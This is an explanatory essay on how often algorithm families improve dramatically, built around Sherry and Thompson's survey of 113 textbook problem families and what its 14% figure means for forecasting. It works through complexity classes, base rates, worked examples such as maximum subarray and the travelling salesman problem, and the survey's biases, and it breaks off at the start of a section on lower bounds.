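# How often families of algorithms improve dramatically, and what that implies for forecasting AI

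## What counts as an algorithm family and as a large gain

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an answer. For example, one algorithm might put a list of names in alphabetical order, and another might use a road map to find the shortest route between two towns. Most common computing problems have several algorithms, and the later ones often need far less work than the first. Computers therefore solve problems faster than they used to because both the machines and the algorithms have improved. Engineers have tracked improvements in the machines closely for decades, but people long relied on single striking cases to judge progress in algorithms. In 2010, for instance, US presidential science advisers cited a 43,000-fold gain in linear programming (a method of planning under constraints). Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* uses this as an example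 of a claim nobody should generalise from. A forecaster who wants to know how often such gains happen needs a count across many problems, which requires first deciding what to count.

### Families

An algorithm family is the set of all algorithms that solve one stated problem. One such problem is comparison sorting, which means putting a list in order when the only way to work out the order is to check which of two items comes first. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, until a pass needs no swaps. Merge sort merges neighbouring single items into sorted pairs, the pairs into sorted fours, and so on until one sorted list remains. Both produce the same output, so they belong to the same family. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), the main survey of such families, counts 18 algorithms for comparison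 sorting.

Where one family stops and the next begins is partly a matter of judgement. Any number of special cases, such as multiplying matrices that consist mostly of zeros, could be called families. Sherry and Thompson leave special cases out unless a textbook treats them separately, which is why sorting without comparisons, possible when the items are whole numbers in a small range, has its own family. Their earlier draft had 128 families, including a single sorting family with 25 algorithms, while the published article has 113. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, cleared up some ambiguous cases in the same data and arrived at 118. Algorithm Wiki, the public database that grew out of this work, has four separate entries in its *Algorithm Families* list for self-balancing trees, a way of storing data so that look-ups stay fast: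 creation, insertion, deletion and search. Counting those as one family would change the denominator of every percentage.

### Counting steps

An algorithm's running time in seconds depends on the machine, so computer scientists count steps instead and ask how the count grows with the size of the input, n. Bubble sort may need about n passes over n items, so its steps grow like n². Merge sort needs about log n rounds of merging (log n is the number of times you can halve n before reaching 1), and each round handles all n items, so its steps grow like n log n. This growth is the algorithm's time complexity. It leaves out constant factors and smaller terms, so a sorting method that takes 0.5(n² + n) steps counts as n². Unless stated otherwise, it refers to the worst case, the input of size n that takes the most steps, so nobody has to guess which inputs will turn up in practice.

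The table shows what four growth rates mean in steps.

| Growth | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n log n | 33 | 664 | about 20 million |
| n² | 100 | 10,000 | 1 trillion |
| n³ | 1,000 | 1 million | 10¹⁸ |
| 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | a number with 301,030 digits |

At a billion steps per second, processing a million items takes 0.02 seconds with an n log n algorithm, 17 minutes with n² and 32 years with n³. A 2ⁿ algorithm needs about 40 trillion years for just 100 items.

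Leaving out constant factors can mislead for small inputs. An exercise in Bowdoin College's *CPS 130 Homework 1* compares an insertion sort (another simple n² method) that takes 8n² steps with a merge sort that takes 64n log n. The insertion sort takes fewer steps up to n = 43. At a million items it takes about 6,000 times as many as the merge sort, whose larger constant no longer matters. For some algorithms, though, the crossover comes only at inputs too large to matter in practice. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm for multiplying matrices and its successors have excellent time complexity but, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, no implementations, because their constants are enormous.

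The last row of the table shows exponential time, and the other rows show polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows like a fixed power of n or more slowly, and in exponential time if it grows like a constant raised to the power n. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, compares exponential time to guessing the combination of a lock. Each extra ten-digit dial multiplies the possibilities by ten, so guessing is tedious with four dials and infeasible with fifty. A machine a million times faster can handle only six more dials in the same time.

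Multiplication went through this change long before computers. Teaching slides from Princeton University list the methods for multiplying two numbers of N binary digits. Repeated addition takes N × 2ᴺ steps, the method children learn at school takes N², Karatsuba's method of 1962 takes about N¹·⁵⁸, and Schönhage and Strassen's method of 1971 takes fewer still. For numbers of 100 binary digits (about 30 decimal digits), the school method takes less work than repeated addition by a factor of about 10²⁸. Karatsuba's method reduces the work by another factor of seven, ignoring constants.

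Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, defends the line between polynomial and exponential time on empirical grounds. Polynomial time has coincided with "efficient in practice" so often that complexity theorists became comfortable treating them as the same. The line is also convenient because a polynomial-time algorithm that calls another polynomial-time algorithm as a subroutine is still polynomial. Aaronson acknowledges that there are exceptions, since an algorithm that took 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice be much faster than one that took n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. At n = 1 billion, the exponential one needs about 22,000 steps, while the polynomial one at n = 2 already needs a number of steps more than 3,000 digits long. Some growth rates also fall between the two classes.

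### Three yardsticks for a gain

Suppose somebody finds a better algorithm. How much better is it? People answer in three different units, often without saying which.

*Steps saved* is the old number of steps divided by the new number, for the same input size. *Size gained* compares the largest input that can be processed in a given running time before and after the improvement. *Hardware saved* is how much less hardware is needed to finish the same job by the same deadline.

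The first two can give very different results. For example, a computer might have a budget of 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion. Advance A cuts an algorithm's running time from 2ⁿ steps to 2^(n/2), and Advance B, on an unrelated problem, cuts another's from n³ to n². For each advance, the steps saved are measured at the largest input the old algorithm could handle within the budget.

| | Old limit | Steps saved at that size | New limit | Size gained |
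|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance A | n = 40 | about 1,000,000-fold | n = 80 | 2-fold |
| Advance B | n ≈ 10,300 | about 10,300-fold | n ≈ 1,050,000 | about 100-fold |

A is the greater advance by a factor of about 100 when measured by steps saved, but B is greater by a factor of about 50 when measured by size gained. Both rankings are reasonable, since A is better for a user who has many problems of size 40 to solve and B is better for a user whose data keep growing. With exponential algorithms, even huge savings in steps generally produce only small increases in solvable size. A second calculation in Bowdoin College's solutions shows this by varying the running time instead of the algorithm. At a million steps a second, extending the run from one second to one month raises the solvable n from a million to 2.6 trillion for an algorithm that takes n steps, from 1,000 to 1.6 million for n²,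 and from about 20 to 41 for 2ⁿ.

If hardware means only processor speed, an algorithm that cuts the number of steps by some factor cuts the hardware needed by the same factor. In an example from Washington State University's *Summary*, a supercomputer sorts a million numbers by insertion sort in 5.6 hours, and a personal computer 100 times slower does it by merge sort in 17 minutes. Merge sort took 2,000 times fewer steps, so it could have matched the supercomputer's time on a machine 2,000 times slower. The two savings can differ once hardware also includes memory and the number of processors. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) points out that splitting a job among many processors finishes it sooner but leaves the total amount of computation unchanged. A count based on time complexity also leaves out gains from engineering a program for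 the machine it runs on. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes how Charles Leiserson and colleagues did this with a naive program that multiplied two 4,000 by 4,000 matrices, cutting its running time from about six hours to under half a second, a gain of roughly 60,000-fold.

Sherry and Thompson chose to measure steps saved. They considered size gained but rejected it because it requires an assumption about how much computing power the user has, as the budget of 2⁴⁰ steps above illustrates. Measuring steps saved requires choosing n, because the gain can depend on it. Going from n steps to log n, for example, is a 2-fold gain at n = 4 and a 4-fold gain at n = 16. For nearest-neighbour search, the problem of finding the stored item most similar to a new one, they put the historical gain at 15-fold for a hundred items and about 4 million-fold for a hundred million. Gains that grow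 with the input are scale-dependent, and describing one as "a thousand times faster" means little without giving n.

### The hardware baseline

A gain also needs something to stand beside. The usual comparison is the growth in processor performance on SPECInt, a suite of test programs that work mainly with whole numbers. In *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, Sherry and Thompson put the hardware improvement since 1978 at 50,000-fold, and the series they use, from the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson, runs to 2017. That is 39 years. The constant yearly factor that compounds to 50,000 over 39 years is

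50,000^(1/39) = e^(10.82/39) ≈ 1.32,

or growth of about 32% a year.

The growth rate varied widely, though. Florida State University's *Concepts Introduced in Chapter 1* reproduces Hennessy and Patterson's breakdown: about 22% a year until the mid-1980s, 52% from 1986 to 2003, 23% until 2011, less than 12% until 2015, and 3.5% after that. Compounded, those rates give a gain of roughly 53,000-fold, which is close enough to the round figure to trust it. The choice of period therefore matters a lot when comparing algorithms with processors. An algorithm family that improves by 15% a year is well below the 39-year average for processors, but well above their rate at the end of that period.

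To set algorithms against this baseline, Sherry and Thompson convert their gains to yearly rates in the same way:

yearly improvement = (old steps ÷ new steps)^(1/t) − 1,

where t is the number of years. The formula spreads a sudden event over a long period. A single 1,000-fold advance in a family with 20 years of history comes out at 41% a year, which beats the hardware. The same advance in a family with 60 years of history comes out at 12%, which does not. Nobody using the algorithm ever experienced 12% a year. They experienced nothing for decades and then a 1,000-fold jump, or the jump first and nothing afterwards.

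The survey's top category, which is what people usually mean by transformative improvement, contains families with an average gain of more than 1,000% a year. That is at least an 11-fold improvement every year, or about 26 billion-fold in a decade. In practice, a family has to go from exponential to polynomial time to reach this category, because lowering the exponent of a polynomial running time is almost never enough.

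### Base rates, and which rate

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class, and it serves as the starting point for a forecast. Choosing the reference class is a known problem in the philosophy of probability because, as Hájek observes in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. He argues that the problem extends well beyond the frequency view of probability, where most philosophers had located it. A forecast about one algorithm family concerns an individual case, and Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, describe the traditional form of the problem as an obstacle to estimating the probability of such a case.

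By Sherry and Thompson's count, 14% of algorithm families saw transformative improvement, and 31% began with an algorithm that took exponential time or worse. If all the transformed families came from that 31%, the base rate would be about 45% for that group and zero for the rest. Applying 14% to every family would then give a forecast that is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

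Even with the reference class settled, the same record gives at least three different rates. Suppose a record follows 100 families for 50 years each and contains 150 advances, 14 of which are large and occur in different families. The share of families that ever had a large advance is 14 in 100, or 14%. The chance of a large advance per family per year is 14 in 5,000 family-years, or 0.28%. The chance that a given advance is large is 14 in 150, or about 9%. These numbers are made up but not far from the real ones, since the survey's 113 families had 163 improvements, or 1.44 each. The 50 years is only a round figure.

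These rates are easy to mix up, partly because they can look alike. Sherry and Thompson also give a 1.55% yearly chance that a family will go from n³ to n², and a 0.5% yearly chance that it will go from n² to n. At a steady 0.5% a year, a quadratic family has a 14% chance of becoming linear within 30 years, which is unrelated to the other 14% figure.

Based on the imaginary record, a particular family has about a 1.4% chance of a transformative gain in the next five years. Quoting the share of families instead would overstate that chance tenfold. The same yearly chance implies a probability of about 75% that at least one of the hundred families will see such a gain in those five years, provided the families are independent and the yearly chance holds steady. If researchers have just announced an improvement whose size nobody knows yet, the figure to start from is the 9%.

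## The survey of 113 textbook problem families

To get the 14% figure, Sherry and Thompson first reviewed the coursework of 20 leading computer science programmes and chose the 11 subfields that overlapped most between them, including combinatorics, cryptography, databases, robotics and bioinformatics. For each subfield they took one textbook per decade for six decades, starting with the 1960s. This gave them 57 books rather than 66, because some subfields had no textbooks in the early decades. They favoured books that research papers, Wikipedia pages and other textbooks often cite. For recent books, which have had little time to collect citations, they also considered Amazon and Google reviews.

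Sherry and Thompson then took the problems from the textbooks' chapters, subheadings and indexes. This left them little choice over which problems to include, which matters because anyone listing algorithms from memory will mostly recall the ones that improved. They searched journals, theses, course material and Wikipedia for more algorithms that solved the same problems, drawing on more than 1,137 research papers in all. They dropped any problem that no research paper had directly addressed, which removed teaching puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. This left 113 families, with an average of eight algorithms each.

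### Which algorithms count

Only 276 of those 900 or so algorithms affect the results. They are the first algorithm in each of the 113 families and 163 later ones whose worst-case time complexity is lower than that of every earlier algorithm in the family. Using less memory or spreading the same work over more processors does not count as an improvement. Sherry and Thompson also left out every method that returns an approximate answer, and they left out quantum algorithms because the hardware for them was not yet available. Algorithm Wiki's *Research* page lists later surveys of several of these excluded areas.

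The survey measures improvement in steps saved, which Thompson explained to Gordon as the number of extra tasks that the same computing power can handle after an algorithm improves. When Sherry and Thompson convert a family's total gain to a yearly rate, they count years from 1940 at the earliest. A 1,000-fold gain by 2019 on a problem that the ancient Greeks could already solve would therefore come out at about 9% a year, rather than the roughly 0.3% it would be if counted from antiquity.

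Some inputs have more than one size. A road network, for example, has a number of junctions and a number of roads, and an algorithm's running time may depend on both. In such cases Sherry and Thompson generally looked up the ratio between the sizes in at least three studies and kept it fixed as the input grew. For matrices they let n stand for the number of entries, so the school method of multiplying two N by N matrices takes n^1.5 steps, which most textbooks would write as N³. For three families the first and last running times had such different forms that no ratio made sense, which left 110 families with a rate.

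### A trillion-fold gain at 93% a year

The maximum subarray problem shows how the arithmetic works. The task is to find which unbroken stretch of a list of numbers has the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, −2, the answer is 4, −1, 6, with a sum of 9. The brute-force method tries every possible start and end and adds up each stretch from scratch, which takes about n³ steps. Keeping a running total while extending a stretch avoids repeated additions and reduces the work to n². Michael Shamos's method cuts the list in half, solves each half separately and then checks the stretches that cross the cut. It takes n log n steps.

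Joseph Kadane's method reads the list only once. Kadane (2023) explains in *Two Kadane Algorithms for the Maximum Sum Subarray Problem* that the best stretch can never begin with a part that adds up to less than zero, because cutting that part off would raise the total. So the method keeps a running total and restarts from the next number whenever the total falls below zero. In the example, the total goes 3, −2, then restarts at 4 and continues 3, 9, 7. The answer is 9, the highest value the total reaches.

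The dates in the table come from Algorithm Wiki's *1D Maximum Subarray (Maximum Subarray Problem)*, and the last column assumes a billion steps per second.

| Method | Year | Steps | Steps at n = 1 million | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 1977 | n³ | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |
| Grenander | 1977 | n² | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| Shamos | 1978 | n log n | about 20 million | 0.02 seconds |
| Kadane | 1982 | n | 1 million | 0.001 seconds |

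From the first row to the last, the steps fall by a factor of 10¹², or a trillion. Spread over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, where the survey's data end, that is

(10¹²)^(1/42) − 1 ≈ 0.93,

or 93% a year. Spread over the five years in which it happened, it is (10¹²)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 250, or about 25,000% a year. The long average also depends on the size of the input. It is 39% for a list of a thousand numbers and 168% for a billion.

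The gain may have taken even less than five years. Kadane recalls that Shamos presented the n log n method at a seminar in the late 1970s and said that he and Jon Bentley were having trouble proving it was the best possible. Kadane proposed the one-pass method on the spot. Bentley wrote the story down about five years later and published it in 1984. If the seminar took place in 1979, the whole trillion-fold gain took two years, or about 100 million per cent a year. The 42-year average would be the same. This is a point in favour of the survey's long averages, since discovery dates are often uncertain and a rate over a short period depends heavily on them.

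### The distribution of rates

The results for the 110 families depend strongly on input size. In the table, the numbers of families are calculated from the percentages, and the last column shows what the median rate would add up to over 50 years.

| Input size n | Families that beat hardware | Median yearly rate | Median rate over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% (20 families) | 6% | 18-fold |
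| 1 million | 30% (33 families) | 15% | about 1,100-fold |
| 1 billion | 43% (47 families) | 28% | about 230,000-fold |

Hardware that improves 32% a year becomes about a million times better in 50 years. The median family's improvement is smaller than that even for problems with a billion items, and matches it at about 1.06 trillion items.

Improvement rates vary widely around the median. Sherry and Thompson describe two large clusters with some values in between. Just under half the families show little or no improvement even on large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. If the same 15 or so families make up that top cluster at every input size, then other families rarely improved faster than hardware on small inputs. That would leave only about five that did so at a thousand items, compared with about 32 at a billion.

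The median is also sensitive to which families were sampled. Almost half the families are bunched near zero, so the middle family must be one of the slowest that improved noticeably. With a few more stagnant families in the sample, the median would have been near zero, and the main finding would have been that the typical family barely improves. The share of families that improved faster than hardware would have changed much less.

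Sherry and Thompson's earlier draft partly tests this sensitivity, because it grouped the same literature into 128 families, 125 of them with rates. The shares that beat hardware were 17%, 30% and 45%, the three medians were the same as in the published article, and the top cluster held 13%. The top-cluster percentages imply 16 transformed families in the draft and 15 in the published article. Both versions have about 35 families that started in exponential time, so the regrouping mostly removed families that started with faster algorithms, and it barely changed the main result. This is a weak test, though, because both versions used the same textbooks and largely the same rules.

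### Why polynomial gains almost never qualify

The computing time for maximum subarray fell from 32 years to a thousandth of a second, but the problem is not in the top cluster. That cluster's threshold of 1,000% a year compounds to 11⁵⁰, or about 10⁵², over 50 years. For an input of a million items, lowering the exponent by one saves a factor of 10⁶. To reach the threshold, a family would have to lower its exponent by almost nine, for instance from n¹⁰ to a little more than n, and few textbook problems start near n¹⁰.

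A family that goes from exponential to polynomial time easily exceeds the threshold of 1,000% a year. With only 1,000 items, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹ steps and n³ is 10⁹. The change saves a factor of about 10²⁹², or an average of roughly 700,000-fold every year for 50 years. So if Sherry and Thompson had set the threshold at 500% or 10,000% instead, mostly the same families would have exceeded it. The exceptions would be very young families, since a trillion-fold gain exceeds 1,000% a year if the family is less than 12 years old.

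### Brute force as the starting point

A family can show a large total gain only if its first algorithm was slow, and the first algorithm is often brute force. How much this matters depends on whether anyone ever relied on the brute-force method.

Matrix chain multiplication is one of the families that Sherry and Thompson say had an exponential speed-up. The problem is to choose the order in which to multiply a row of matrices. All orders give the same product, but some need much less arithmetic. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021), an MIT master's thesis that Thompson supervised, gives the example of a 6 by 5 matrix A, a 5 by 8 matrix B and an 8 by 4 matrix C. Multiplying A by B first takes 432 multiplications in total, while multiplying B by C first takes 280. Brute force checks every order, and for 20 matrices there are about 1.8 billion.

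In 1973 Sadashiva Godbole showed how to solve the problem in n³ steps with dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman had introduced 20 years earlier. This technique solves small parts of a problem, stores the answers and uses them to build larger ones. For 20 matrices, n³ is 8,000. In the early 1980s T. C. Hu and M. T. Shing reduced the time to n log n. If the family's record started with Godbole's method, its gain at n = 1 million would be about 50 billion-fold, or 71% a year up to 2019. That is well above the hardware baseline but far from transformative, so the family is in the top cluster only because its record includes the step away from brute force.

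Sherry and Thompson's showcase example has the same structure. An optimal binary search tree arranges stored items to minimize the average number of comparisons per search, given how often people look up each item. The naive method takes exponential time. According to the survey, Donald Knuth reduced this to n³ in 1971, and Hu and Alan Tucker reduced it to n log n the same year. Some of these details are doubtful. Young, a computer scientist who has worked on a variant of the problem, gives the running time of Knuth's algorithm as n², and Algorithm Wiki's *Hu–Tucker algorithm (Alphabetic Tree Problem Optimal Binary Search Trees)* lists the faster method under the alphabetic tree problem, a variant in which the data sit only at the ends of the branches. The family would count as transformed either way, since n², n³ and n log n are all polynomial. But all its progress came in a single year,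 and nearly all the measured gain is over a naive method that people may never have used in practice.

The survey's record is a fair guide to how often a new problem turns out to have a fast solution when the only known method is to try all possibilities. But it overstates how often an exponentially better method replaces one that experts have already worked on for years. That rate must be lower than 14%, and perhaps much lower.

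### Exponential gains that score zero

The opposite problem arises for families that started in exponential time and still take exponential time. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through n cities. Brute force compares all orders, roughly n! of them (n × (n − 1) × (n − 2) and so on down to 1). The Held–Karp algorithm of 1962, which takes n² × 2ⁿ steps, is the best known optimal algorithm, according to teaching notes from George Washington University. For each set of cities and each possible final city in that set, it stores only the length of the shortest route. It then uses the lengths for smaller sets to compute those for larger ones, without revisiting the other orders.

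For 20 cities, n! is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ and n² × 2ⁿ is about 420 million, a nearly six-billion-fold reduction. At a billion steps per second, n! steps would take 77 years and n² × 2ⁿ steps less than half a second.

The survey counts this gain as zero, as it does any move from one exponential algorithm to another. Sherry and Thompson explain why with a larger case. At n = 1 billion, going from 2²ⁿ to 2ⁿ steps is an astronomical improvement on paper, but no computer could come close to running the new algorithm. The rule is sensible at the sizes they study, since Held–Karp needs about 10³⁰⁷ steps even for a thousand cities.

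But nobody would run Held–Karp on a thousand cities. In a trillion steps, brute force can handle 14 cities and Held–Karp 30, so a user with 25 deliveries to plan can do it with Held–Karp but not with brute force. The UC Irvine lecture notes *Exact TSP algorithm* suggest that careful algorithm design may matter more for problems without fast algorithms than for problems with them, because running time limits users more.

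The zero rule also affects how to read the finding that almost half the families saw little or no improvement. Liu, who worked with 113 families from the same survey, found 26 whose best known algorithm still takes more than polynomial time. If nearly all of them scored zero, they make up about half of the bottom cluster. Some of these would score zero under any rule. Nederlof (2026), in *An Invitation to “Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems”*, notes that brute force is still the fastest known method for many NP-complete problems, a group in which a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all. For others, such as the travelling salesman problem, the score hides real progress. The finding therefore understates progress for anyone who only needs to solve small instances of exponential problems.

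### Worst cases, exact answers and famous problems

The travelling salesman problem also shows what the survey misses by looking only at worst cases. According to George Washington University's notes, researchers found the provably shortest tour through 85,900 cities in 2006. Held–Karp would have needed a number of steps with more than 25,000 digits. The record came from methods based on linear programming, which the survey's data leave out. These methods can be very fast on actual maps, even without a better worst-case guarantee.

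Kadane's seminar was partly about this weakness. He and his colleagues thought worst-case analysis was too pessimistic, and their standard example was George Dantzig's method for linear programming, which is very slow in the worst case but had already solved very large problems. Sherry and Thompson use the worst case anyway, partly because it is what most papers report. The information needed for an average-case survey of 113 families mostly does not exist.

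The restriction to exact answers excludes another large body of progress. By 2009, according to the same teaching notes, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.056% of the shortest possible, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company. It is also easy to misclassify papers as giving exact algorithms. Algorithm Wiki's *The traveling-salesman problem* has a table of improvements with a 1974 entry in the row for quadratic time and a 2002 entry in the row for cubic time, although no polynomial-time algorithm for the exact problem is known. If entries like these were counted as exact algorithms, the travelling salesman problem would appear as a transformed family. Nothing indicates that this happened in the published results, and Liu lists the problem as exponential. Still, with only 15 families in the top cluster, two or three such errors would noticeably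 change the 14% figure.

Drawing the problems from textbooks probably raises the share of transformed families. Liu points out that textbook problems are likely to be very well studied, so researchers have had more time and reason to improve their solutions. Textbook authors may also choose a problem because its solution is elegant. Kadane mentions that teachers use maximum subarray as a simple introduction to dynamic programming, and matrix chain multiplication would serve the same purpose. If problems get into textbooks because somebody found a dramatic improvement, a survey of textbooks will overestimate how common such improvements are.

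Two things limit this bias. The textbooks surveyed include some from the 1960s and 1970s, whose authors could not know which problems would later get faster algorithms. Textbooks also cover many problems because they are hard. Liu's list includes graph colouring, vertex cover, set cover and maximum cut, all of which still take exponential time. Even so, 14% is more likely to be too high than too low for a problem that few people work on.

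### Constant factors

Sherry and Thompson checked whether newer algorithms usually had larger constant factors than the ones they replaced, because the survey would then overstate progress. Only 11% of the papers stated how many steps their algorithm takes with constants included, so Sherry and Thompson worked out many of the others from pseudocode, the informal program text that accompanies most published algorithms. For example, counting sort, a method for sorting whole numbers, has a time complexity of n, but its pseudocode has four loops, so they counted 4n steps.

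In this way they obtained step counts for the first and last algorithms of 65% of the families. For each family they calculated the total gain at n = 1 million with and without constants, and the two numbers were nearly identical. In the families that had gone from exponential to polynomial time, the constants had even shrunk, by 28% on average.

The other 35% of families are a concern because complicated algorithms tend to have large constants and are also the hardest to count. Fast matrix multiplication is the known exception, because its constants are enormous. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 takes about N^2.376 steps to multiply two N by N matrices, while the school method takes N³. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, that is a 75-fold gain if constants are ignored, but the algorithm is no faster in practice. Sherry and Thompson concede that their check may not extend to the families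 they could not count, but they regard cases like matrix multiplication as rare.

If an undetected constant in a family had grown tenfold over 42 years, the family's yearly growth factor would be about 1.056 times too high. A family at the median of 15% would really have improved by about 9% a year, which is a serious error. A family at 1,000% would drop to about 940%, but the ones that went from exponential to polynomial time are so far above the threshold that they would stay above it. The medians and the comparisons with hardware therefore depend on the constants not having grown much, while the 14% figure does not.

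### Fourteen per cent or seven

According to a footnote to the constant-factor check, 7% of cases went from exponential to polynomial time. That is hard to reconcile with the 14% in the top cluster, because the two shares should be about equal if that change is practically the only way into the cluster. The draft has the same mismatch, with 13% in the main text and 7% in the footnote.

One possible explanation is that the footnote covers only families with reconstructed step counts. If the transformed families were as easy to reconstruct as the rest, 65% of the 14% would appear there, or about 9% of all families, which is not far from 7%. Another is that some families entered the top cluster without reaching polynomial time. Some running times grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than any exponential, and a family that moved from exponential time to one of these could easily improve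 by more than 1,000% a year. Sherry and Thompson's wording allows for this, since they give the change to polynomial time only as an example of what put families in the cluster.

Liu's data allow a rough cross-check. About 35 families started in exponential time, and 26 still take more than polynomial time, a difference of 9 families, or 8%, which agrees better with the footnote. However, the 26 include families with running times between polynomial and exponential. There are strong theoretical reasons to think that 22 of them require exponential time, but the other 4 may have moved from exponential to an in-between time. Adding those 4 gives 13 families, or 12%, which removes most of the discrepancy. The subtraction is approximate because Liu also clarified some problem statements and split some families before counting.

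The most defensible reading is that about 14% of the families had an enormous average gain, and that between 7% and 14% went from exponential to polynomial time. The range is wider among the 35 families that started out exponential, where 8 families would be 23% and 15 would be 43%. For a forecaster with a new problem of that type, this uncertainty matters more than the difference between 13% and 14%. Somebody could probably settle the matter by checking each family in the current data, which can be exported from Algorithm Wiki's *About* page.

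### How precise the 14% is

Fifteen families out of 110 is a small number to base a rate on. If the 110 were a random sample from a much larger population of problems, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) for the share of transformed families in that population would be roughly 8% to 21%. For the lower count of 8 families, it would be about 4% to 14%.

The families are not a random sample, and they are not independent of each other. Liu's list has separate entries for colouring a graph with three colours and with four, for two closely related ways of splitting up database tables, and for the same type of differential equation in two and in three dimensions. Dynamic programming took both matrix chain multiplication and optimal search trees out of exponential time, so two of the roughly 15 successes are partly the result of one idea. Because there are fewer than 110 independent cases,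 the interval for sampling uncertainty alone should be wider than 8% to 21%. The interval also does not reflect the bias towards famous problems, which a longer list from the same textbooks would not reduce.

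## When large gains arrive and how much room is left

The 14% figure covers everything that happened to the families over periods of up to 80 years. A forecaster also needs to know when in a family's history the gains arrived, and whether the family can still improve. An exponential-time problem defined last year and one studied since 1960 may belong to the same reference class, but their prospects are very different.

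### Improvement by decade

Progress on the textbook problems peaked in the 1970s. By Sherry and Thompson's count, researchers improved 34% of the existing algorithm families in that decade and founded 23 new ones. Both figures fell afterwards. Liu, who reproduces the same series, gives 33% for the share improved in the 1970s and 7% for the 2010s. The 1970s share is equivalent to a steady rate of 3.9% a year, at which a family waits about 25 years on average for its next improvement. The 2010s share is equivalent to 0.7% a year, which makes the average wait nearly 140 years.

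Regrouping the families changes these numbers only slightly. In the earlier draft with 128 families, Sherry and Thompson found that 30% improved in the 1970s, still more than four times the share for the 2010s.

The shares for each decade count improvements of any size. Going from n^2.9 to n^2.8 steps, a 4-fold gain at a million items, counts as much as going from 2ⁿ to n³. The shares therefore show how often researchers found a better algorithm, and the 7% for the 2010s could include no transformative gains.

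### The yearly chance of moving to a faster class

To separate large steps from small ones, Sherry and Thompson sort running times into classes such as linear, quadratic (n²), cubic (n³) and exponential. They then estimate the chance that a family moves from one class to another in a given year. For a move from class a to class b, the calculation for each year is

families that moved from a to b ÷ (families in a at the end of the previous year + families that entered a during the year).

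The estimate averages this fraction over every year from 1940 to 2019. Suppose 20 families were cubic at the end of 1974, one new cubic family appeared in 1975, and one of the 21 became quadratic that year. The fraction for 1975 would be 1/21, or 4.8%. The denominator includes families that entered during the year because a family can move twice in one year, as optimal binary search trees did in 1971.

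This is the source of the two rates mentioned earlier, 1.55% a year from cubic to quadratic time and 0.5% a year from quadratic to linear. At constant rates, half the cubic families would become quadratic within 44 years, and half the quadratic ones would become linear within 138 years. Each rate covers only one type of improvement. A quadratic family can also move to n log n time, so its yearly chance of improving at all is higher than 0.5%.

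The formula gives every year the same weight, however few families existed at the time. Over 80 years, an average of 0.5% means the yearly fractions add up to 0.4. A single move in a year with four quadratic families would add 0.25 to that sum, compared with 0.025 in a year with 40. A few early successes could therefore account for most of the average. If these moves became rarer after the 1970s, as improvements in general did, both averages are too high for a forecast made today.

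The classes are also coarse. Sherry and Thompson round running times up, so an n^2.7 algorithm counts as cubic. In their draft, they measured matrix problems by the side length N, so matrix multiplication stayed in the cubic class even as its exponent fell from 3 to 2.376. In the published article, they measured by the number of entries, so even the school method counts as quadratic. The rate for improvements from quadratic to linear rose from 0.41% in the draft to 0.5% in the article, after that change and the regrouping of families. Forecasters can rely on such rates to one significant digit at best.

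### Leaps out of exponential time

Of the 113 families, about 35 (31%) started in exponential time, 50% in polynomial time that was quadratic or slower, and 19% in n log n time or better. Later discoveries could do little to speed up the last group. At a million items, even going from n log n to n saves only a factor of 20.

A crude yearly rate of transformative improvement divides the roughly 15 transformed families by the number of family-years in the record. If the 110 families had been under study for 50 years each, the rate would be

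15 ÷ (110 × 50) ≈ 0.27% a year.

The 50 years is an assumption, since some families date from the 1940s or earlier and others are much younger. Counting only families that started in exponential time raises the rate to 15 ÷ (35 × 50), or 0.86%. This is still too low for a family that remains exponential, because the denominator includes years after a leap, when a family could not leap again. If the 15 families that leapt did so after five years on average, the families spent about 20 × 50 + 15 × 5 = 1,075 years in exponential time, and the rate is 1.4% a year. With the lower count of 8 families that reached polynomial time, it is 0.6%.

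All these calculations assume that a large gain is equally likely at any point in a family's life, but the best-documented cases suggest otherwise. In Sherry and Thompson's data, all the improvement in algorithms for optimal binary search trees came in 1971, with none in the next 48 years. Edit distance is the problem of finding the fewest single-letter changes that turn one string of letters into another. Liu dates its first quadratic algorithm to 1968, and the only later speed-up on her chart is too small to change its class.

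Matrix chain multiplication is harder to date. Liu dates its n³ method to 1973 in her text but in her chart to 1953, the year dynamic programming appeared. Researchers therefore found the method either almost as soon as they had dynamic programming or 20 years later. The choice of date does not affect whether the family counts as transformed, but it changes any estimate of how long leaps take.

An invented example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose 12 of the 35 exponential families leapt within five years of their first algorithm and 3 more did during the next 45 years. A new family then has a 34% chance of a leap in its first five years. A family that has gone five years without one has about a 0.3% chance a year, or 1.4% over the next five years. Assuming a constant rate would give about 6.6% for both, which is about a fifth of the correct figure for the new family and almost five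 times the correct figure for the old one.

The survey does not give the time from first algorithm to leap for all the transformed families. Even if it did, the starting date would often be arbitrary, because many first algorithms are brute-force methods that nobody needed to discover. Still, the average rate is fairly clearly too low an estimate for a problem that few people have tried, and much too high for one that has resisted decades of work.

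### How researchers prove that no faster algorithm exists

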